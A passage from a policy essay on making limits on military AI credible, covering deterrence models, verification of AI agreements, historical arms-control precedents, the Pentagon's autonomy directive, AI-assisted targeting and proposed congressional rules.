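A state's δ also falls when it doubts there will be a next period. Suppose a government values next year's payoffs at 0.95 of this year's but sees a one-in-five chance that a war will end the rivalry before then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is enough to sustain restraint if the rival would notice a breach at once, but not if the breach would stay hidden for three years.

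A high δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to break the rule, each does best by breaking it too, no matter how patient it is.

Punishing every breach forever is also dangerous because some breaches are accidents. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount how Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could set off a similar escalation. States can respond more mildly to a first incident, but that also weakens the deterrent against deliberate cheating.

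### Why use is harder to check than objects

An inspector can count missiles or measure a launcher. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval can be physically identical to one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that even if inspectors could examine the software, a state could update it after they left, which is far quicker than building another missile.

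One option is to use devices that would monitor the software continuously and report any change. These devices need further technical work, and they could make an innocent update on the eve of a conflict look like a breach to the other side.

States could also regulate what outsiders can see. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because nobody could easily check the warheads. A similar treaty on AI might ban all small armed drones, including those with a human pilot. That would be much easier to check than a ban on autonomy alone, but armies would give up far more because they now depend on these drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

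States could also agree on rules about visible behaviour, such as how autonomous ships should act near other vessels. Lamberth and Scharre expect that an adversary could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control, so rules about visible behaviour would not help with the promise made in Lima.

Thorough inspection also exposes secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other may respond with war or an arms race. The first state can let the second monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitor gains a military advantage and reneges on the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

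Suppose that in the repeated game a rival has a fixed chance q of detecting a breach in each period. With the original payoffs, restraint holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + q), so a state with a δ of 0.8 will keep the rule only if q is at least 0.25. If inspections that thorough would also show the rival where to strike, the state will refuse them. It might accept inspections with a q of 0.1, but those would not deter it from cheating.

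Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections so it could be sure Germany was weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could count by spying. Most of the superpowers' Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

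The trade-off looks severe for AI. An inspector who examined a targeting system's code would learn what the system fails to recognise, which is what an enemy needs to know to fool it.

### Which checks are ready

Most research on checking AI agreements concerns very large computing projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on how states could oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared projects follow the rules and that nobody is running undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to do this.

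| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but using them against a hostile state raises unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
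| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready now, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but people can lie |
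| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | In use already, but hard for third parties to confirm |

The chip-based and device-based methods will probably remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about physical access, since inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable today, but as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would include short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

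These methods are poorly suited to limits on use. Baker and colleagues mostly exclude small-scale computing, and they note that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. For example, a targeting program can run on a chip inside a drone. Governments now mostly verify their own compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the multi-party verification that military uses would need.

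Human sources may be more useful here than the research on data centres implies. A few engineers can run a small model in secret, but an army that stops requiring human approval for strikes has to tell thousands of operators and rewrite their training. Some of them will talk, and in wartime the enemy will capture manuals and drones. Human sources and captured equipment don't help with nuclear command, where a government could limit knowledge of a change to a small group.

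### How long a rival has to respond

Hidden cheating uses up the time a rival has to respond. The economist Gan (2026) models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress at first comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source fades as the gap closes.

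In an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has to cheat with. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries never changes.

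Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A cheater caught in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. If q is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.32. Evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383/w. As the window shrinks, deterrence needs more monitoring.

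In the example, monitoring that produces m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after month 18.9 of the pause.

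| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Each side needs two months to restart after finding a breach | 10.9 |
| Both commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

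By month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, the time left is shorter than a cheater would need to catch up, so the game no longer applies. That month is therefore not the point at which deterrence fails.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The baseline also keeps the time for answering a breach by the leader fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may last only until month 12.4. The monitoring cost includes resources but not the harm from exposed secrets, so the problem Coe and Vaynman describe would add to it. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

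The model is about building AI, so its numbers don't apply to rules about using it, but the idea of a response window does. An army that requires people to approve strikes keeps buying drones that could operate without approval, so the breach it could commit gets larger every year. The window is also likely to be much shorter than in Gan's example, since engineers may need only days to remove the approval step.

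But the rival could respond just as quickly by removing its own approval step. When Gan assumes the two countries are equal, the outcome depends on how long a lead a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. The length of that lead also matters for limits on use. In a long war of attrition, a few weeks of secret advantage would probably not decide the outcome, and the enemy would have time to notice and respond. In a surprise attack on an enemy's air defences or nuclear forces, a few hours might be enough.

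### Submarines, lasers and no first use

Before the First World War, the law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply. But as Lamberth and Scharre explain, a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so obeying the rule could mean losing the submarine.

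Germany abandoned these rules in 1915, then promised in May 1916 to follow them again after the United States threatened to break relations. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that unrestricted attacks would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Germany resumed the attacks in February 1917, and the United States declared war in April. German leaders had expected this but thought they would win before American troops could make a difference.

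Governments wrote the old submarine rules into a treaty in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936, and by 1939 more than forty states had accepted them. Germany soon broke them again. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not count this toward his sentence, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

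The ban on blinding lasers has held much better. In 1995 states agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban covers the purpose of the weapon and sets no limit on a laser's power, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. It has no inspectors and is in principle as hard to check as a rule on AI, yet Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success.

Blinding lasers offered armies little that ordinary weapons didn't, and no army had come to rely on them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. When the gain from breach (G) is small, even weak verification may be enough. Ten years ago, when software was worse at finding targets, requiring a person to approve strikes looked like a limit with a small G, but ten years from now it may look more like the submarine rules.

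China promised on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It has kept the promise for more than sixty years, although it has not fought a major war that would have tested it. For decades the best evidence for the pledge was that China had few warheads and was thought to store most of them apart from their missiles, which suits a force meant only for retaliation.

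That evidence is getting weaker. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Pentagon reports have also suggested that Beijing might consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces, or if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. China's 2013 defence white paper left out the pledge, which alarmed foreign analysts. Officials said the policy was unchanged, and later papers restored the pledge.

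A larger arsenal does not prove that China has abandoned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since a state that fears losing its weapons in an enemy's first strike also has reason to build more. But outsiders have good reason not to rely on the pledge alone. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, and East German records that became public after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned for early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

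### Competitive pressure in 2026

The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more valuable. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack without a link is more likely to hit its target. Some units instead keep the pilot in control through a thin optical fibre that trails behind the drone. Nobody can jam the fibre, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. Where such an alternative works well enough, an army gains less by letting drones attack without human approval.

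Russia has the most obvious interest in avoiding new limits while it is at war. It opposed a treaty at the UN weapons conference in November. Jurist reported that it also raised procedural objections and cited its 2024 paper, which called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. China told the same UN forum in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Such a ban would be the hardest to check, because every army could keep the weapons ready.

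The United States is reorganizing its forces around the technology. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth said that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is also creating new military specialties so that people can build careers in autonomous warfare.

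Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the new command. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new unified command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate the powers already available if Congress did not act. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale and win "the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than the United States.

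A command like this doesn't breach any promise, and its officers could keep people in charge of every strike. But foreign governments can see the budget, the speeches and the number of drones, not how strictly the command will keep people in charge, so they are likely to plan for the worst.

In Europe the pressure is economic. The EU's AI Act places duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including some that police, border officials and courts use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to a package of changes at the end of June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new regulation moved the main deadline back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and others to August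 2028.

Supporters of the changes to the EU AI Act spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", as Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and complains that the changes only bought time. But the changes also extended restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The delay did not repeal the duties or change the ban on live facial recognition by police. Still, a package meant largely to help companies compete also gave state agencies more time without the new duties.

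Baker and colleagues saw a similar retreat in 2025 in the United States and China. Each government appeared to be backing away from stricter proposals on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind the other. In terms of the repeated game, each was acting as though the other had already breached.

### Is it worth holding back alone?

Critics of arms control, such as the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, think restraint only handicaps the side that practises it. NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is so keen to protect agreements that it avoids confronting violations and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly fits this description, since the United States stayed in it for years after accusing Russia of a violation.

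The record of wars also gives critics some support. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democratic institutions made states somewhat more likely to keep their word after an enemy had broken its word, but Morrow still concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

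One-sided limits can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. In Gan's simulations, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the cap slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up. The chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%.

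The same model also gives the leader a reason to pause alone. If it does so for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the overall risk falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a 12-month pause by both. This result depends on the leader starting far enough ahead, and on the assumption that the follower stops being a danger once the leader finishes first. If the follower's programme continues, the risk after a solo pause is 94%.

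Many limits on use are also worth keeping whatever a rival does. Suppose that letting software choose targets causes accidents that lower the state's payoff by 2.5 in every period it does so. In the original game, a state that breaks the rule alone now gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it gets from keeping it. If the rival breaks the rule, the state gets −1.5 from breaking it too and 0 from keeping it. The state does better by keeping the rule in both cases, so it doesn't need to check what the rival is doing. Human control over nuclear launch is probably a limit of this kind, because a machine that acted on a false alarm could get its own country destroyed.

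When one side limits itself, the other sometimes follows. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within days, without a treaty or inspections. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

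The history of American biological weapons supports both sides of this argument. President Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The American decision did not restrain Moscow, but it was sound, mainly because it did not depend on Soviet honesty. The United States lost little by it because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

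When a limit depends on what a rival does, a state can make its promise conditional. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas on the condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. That way, none of them risked being the only one to hold back for long. Such a condition may be harder to apply to AI, because soldiers soon know when the enemy has used gas but may not be able to tell whether a person approved the drone that attacked them.

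## Narrowing a limit by interpretation

A state that finds a limit inconvenient can keep the text and change what it covers. For example, it can redefine what counts as a person approving a drone's attack, classify an activity as outside the rule, or keep a person in the approval process who no longer has the time or information to refuse. It can do this without a vote or a notice period, and go on telling other governments that it obeys the rule.

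Suppose an act that a limit forbids is worth 100 to a state, and the expected loss from an open breach (p × C) is 120, so the state complies. Its lawyers then find a reading that allows the act, and others will punish the state only if they reject that reading. If the rule is vague and the chance of rejection is 0.3, the expected loss falls to 36 and the state goes ahead. If the wording is so plain that the chance of rejection is 0.95, the expected loss is 114 and the state still complies.

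### From assassination to targeted killing

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church published evidence that American officials had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. President Gerald Ford responded in February 1976 with an executive order that banned government employees from taking part in "political assassination". Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978, and Ronald Reagan kept the wider wording in Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which is still in force. None of the three orders defined assassination. Congress never passed the statute that the committee had recommended, so lawyers working for the president decided what the word meant.

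Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, gave the most influential reading in a 1989 memorandum. He reasoned that assassination is a kind of murder, and murder is an unlawful killing, so a lawful killing cannot be an assassination. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants in war, even by surprise. In peacetime a state may lawfully use force in self-defence, which Parks took to include defence against a continuing threat as well as an attack under way.

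The argument is reasonable, since few people think Ford meant to stop soldiers from shooting enemy generals. But it reduces the order to a ban on killings that other law already forbids, just as NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law. From then on, what the order prohibited depended on what counted as a war or a threat, and later administrations widened both definitions.

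In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel criticized its "targeted assassinations" of Palestinian militants as extrajudicial killings. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible, and the Bush administration treated its campaign against al-Qaeda as an armed conflict that could extend beyond any battlefield. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed a suspected al-Qaeda leader in a car in Yemen.

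In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama, said publicly that precise strikes on enemy leaders in an armed conflict or in self-defence were lawful and therefore not assassination. A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 went further. It argued that an American citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader could pose an "imminent" threat without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. In January 2020 Donald Trump ordered a strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, and his administration also claimed self-defence.

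The assassination ban did have some effect. The 9/11 Commission found that in the late 1990s CIA officials believed they could kill Osama bin Laden only during a genuine attempt to capture him, while White House officials thought they had authorized more. In January 2001 Congressman Bob Barr introduced a bill to abolish the ban. The bill did not pass, and within two years repeal was no longer needed to allow targeted killings.

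### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

A similar attempt to narrow the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, met much more resistance. The treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1983 Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on lasers and other devices that might destroy missiles from space. Under the treaty, its scientists could work in laboratories but could not test such a system in orbit.

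In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed such testing after all. The argument came mainly from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. The treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer read this as limiting the ban to the technology of 1972. He also pointed to an agreed statement in which the parties promised to discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them. He argued that the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered lasers.

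Defenders of the older reading answered both points. They argued that the word "currently" suggested the list described the systems of the day and would change with them. The agreed statement also had a purpose on their reading, because the treaty permitted a few fixed defences on land, and the statement stopped either side from deploying lasers there without a further agreement.

After protests from allies and Congress, Secretary of State George Shultz announced within days that the administration thought the broad reading justified but would keep to the narrow one for now. After Democrats won the Senate in November 1986, Sam Nunn became chairman of its Armed Services Committee. In March 1987 he reported that Nixon's officials had told senators in 1972 that the treaty forbade testing space-based lasers. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had objected to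 that ban. Nunn argued that the Senate consents to a treaty as the executive explains it, and that its consent would be worth little if a president could later adopt a different meaning.

Congress then limited missile defence money to tests that fitted the narrow reading, although Republican senators held up the defence bill for months over the restriction. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that presidents could not depart from the shared understanding of that treaty without Senate or congressional approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. When George W. Bush wanted defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited, he had to withdraw from it openly.

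The Senate could resist because it had a public record of what the treaty meant, controlled the money for the tests, and had its own role in treaty-making to protect. By contrast, a single branch of government wrote the assassination ban and interpreted it, partly in secret opinions, and few voters minded the killing of al-Qaeda's leaders.

### What "appropriate" means

The central rule in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons resembles the assassination ban more than the treaty. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "fielding", "operator" and "operating state", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch criticized the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it in 2023.

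The American government has explained the phrase in a way that leaves it open. In a 2018 white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment also doesn't mean control, since a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate autonomously, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

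A commander could therefore meet the requirement by deciding once to send armed drones over a stretch of front for six hours. The drones would have to stay within the area and time the commander intended, but nobody would need to approve their targets. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop, but the directive does not require this. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

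The flexibility makes sense because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less human attention per shot than a weapon used in a city. But it also lets the required level of human judgment fall without any change to the text. Officials might require a person to approve each target this year, each mission next year and each campaign after that, and describe each change as appropriate because the weapon had become more reliable. The scholar Paul Lushenko told Small Wars Journal that another complication is the argument that designers can build the checks into the weapon. On that view, people might make the judgments behind an attack in an office years before it happens.

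### Activities outside the rule

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so a program that chose its own targets and shut down a city's power would need no review under it. The directive also does not govern law enforcement or border control, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

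Other exclusions cover more weapons as armies change. Under the 2023 revision, supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles are exempt from senior review, provided they target equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption mattered little when the Pentagon had few unmanned vehicles, but the Pentagon now wants them in large numbers. A lawyer could argue that a drone over enemy territory qualifies as a deployed vehicle, and that a weapon protecting it may fire on the air defences below.

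The biggest gap may be the software that finds targets. Tan observes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The directive applies the term to systems that can "select and engage targets" without further human action. CSIS argues that this describes a function, so it should apply to any software that performs it, but that people still apply it only to the drone or missile. CSIS proposes a definition that would cover both the software and the weapon.

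Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers, draw the boundary differently in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They write that programs recommending targets "are not weapon systems". They treat these programs as aids to people, who decide whether to strike before any weapon is used.

Suppose software picks out a building from satellite images, an officer approves it and a guided missile destroys it. On Horowitz and Kahn's account, the software is not a weapon, and the missile is only semi-autonomous because an officer chose its target, so senior officials need not review either one. A critic could reply that the software selected the target, since the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. But the directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons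 to find possible targets and point them out to an operator.

Even CSIS's wider definition would not settle this case, because it covers only software that acts without further human intervention. A system stays outside the definition as long as somebody clicks to approve its actions, so the quality of that approval matters a great deal.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. The Pentagon made it a formal program of record in March 2026, according to CSIS. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran.

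That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show that human approval was a formality. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 officer-hours, or about 42 officers on twelve-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. Planners also prepare many of the targets for the first day of a war in advance. Whether approval was meaningful depends on how many people reviewed the targets, what they could see and whether they could refuse.

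If 2% of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, the list contains 20 bad ones. Reviewers who catch eight in ten miss 4, and hurried reviewers who catch one in ten miss 18. In both cases the army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike. It could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by adding known mistakes to the list, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans.

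Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, described human approval that may have been little more than a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that in Gaza they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person a program had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account.

Another concern, besides speed, is that an officer who receives a program's answer can hardly see how the program reached it, though it may weigh the same factors as human planners. Ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough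 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Newsweek, US officials have told the press that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

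The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the software proposed the school or a person had put the site on a list long before. They also cannot tell who ignored the warnings, what the approving officer saw or how long the officer had. The explanations could all be partly true, because old data would mislead both a program and a person, and a reviewer in a hurry would be less likely to look for a newer picture. A human probably made the final decision under any of these explanations, so the assurance that one did does little to explain what went wrong.

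### What the drafts in Congress would fix

The Senate committee's draft defence act would settle some of these questions. Its requirements for supervision and manual control would rule out a weapon that nobody can stop. According to Liang, it would also require that operators receive adequate monitoring data and that records of target selection include the data and logic behind it. An investigator would want those records after a strike like Minab.

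The rule on lethal force is weaker. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), AI could not apply such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the prohibition still depends on the phrase that the directive leaves undefined. The requirements Liang lists cover what the weapon must allow a person to do, but not how much that person must know before approving a strike. Most of the draft comes from a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026). The bill would sort weapons into two levels by the danger to life if they malfunction, which would at least stop officials from giving a lethal drone the same scrutiny as a harmless one.

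Scope could also remain a problem. Parts of the draft come from Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which defines force as kinetic (physical) military force. Under that definition, the rule would not cover cyber attacks. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), covers AI that generates or recommends targets, but only as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so whether it covered a program like Maven would again depend on what counts as a weapon.

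The House committee's draft handles this better. It would direct the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including target development. Clark called this a "big change". But the Pentagon would still decide the guidelines' content, so a final act with the House's scope and the Senate's legal force would be harder to reinterpret than either draft.

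### Bright lines

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most questions in advance, from standards such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which leave those questions to whoever applies the standard later. When a state limits itself, that person usually works for the government that wants to act. A rule with a clear edge gives such an official less room to narrow the limit by interpretation.

Finland, Poland and Ukraine could not plausibly reinterpret a convention that forbids using mines "under any circumstances", so when they wanted mines again they had to leave it or publicly claim to suspend it. A clear ban does not prevent a reversal, but it makes one easier to see. The definitions must be clear too. The ABM Treaty's ban was plain, but Sofaer challenged it through one word in the definition of a missile defence system.

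The main objection to a bright line is that it also forbids harmless or protective uses. A rule that a person must approve every shot would rule out the Patriot missile system and the rapid-fire guns on American warships, which since the 1980s have been able to fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Horowitz and Kahn add that autonomy is a matter of degree, so most weapons can't be accurately classed as either autonomous or not. According to a commentary in Lawfare, outright bans can miss the most common military uses and leave loopholes for states that want to continue. The American government also argues that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties, and a strict ban would prevent that improvement as well as the dangers.

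Human judgment is not always reliable either. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Army Ranger, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. His snipers, machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated that the target was the enemy, so he authorized his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but thinks autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude.

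This suggests setting clear limits on what software may target and where, instead of on autonomy itself. A state might let software fire at incoming missiles over the sea but never let it choose a person as a target. The Pentagon's exemptions already partly follow this pattern, since they cover attacks on equipment but not on people. But the line between equipment and people needs care, because equipment can have people inside. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

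Congress could also set measurable requirements for approval, such as recent imagery for every strike on a building or a cap on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Any cap would be somewhat arbitrary, and commanders would complain that it slowed them down in a crisis. But an investigator could check compliance against the log, which isn't possible with a term as vague as "appropriate".

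## Courts, suppliers and technical locks

An investigator who works for the government that broke a limit may not check the log carefully. A state can make its limit more believable by delegating, which means giving part of the power to enforce or lift the limit to someone or something it does not control. Ulysses did this when he left the ropes to his crew. A government can delegate to judges, to the companies that build its AI, or to a device.

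Delegation adds a cost to breaking the limit, because the government first has to overrule or replace whoever holds the key. If that costs K, the limit holds while

G < p × C + K.

Suppose a breach is worth 200 to a state and its expected punishment is 120. Without a keyholder, the state breaks the limit. If a keyholder adds 100 to the state's losses from a breach (K = 100), the total is 220 and the state keeps the limit. If K later falls to 50, the total is only 170 and the state breaks it. Replacing a keyholder also tends to attract attention, which raises the chance of punishment (p).

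### Lending money to a king

The classic case of delegation concerns the English crown's debts. Seventeenth-century kings sometimes forced their subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying much of what he owed to London's bankers. Lenders could not count on the courts, because the king could dismiss judges who displeased him.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the English crown's promises to repay lenders credible. Parliament gained control over royal finances, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. These changes made it harder for the crown to default, so it could borrow more. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14% on a long-term loan in 1693 and 3% on one in 1739.

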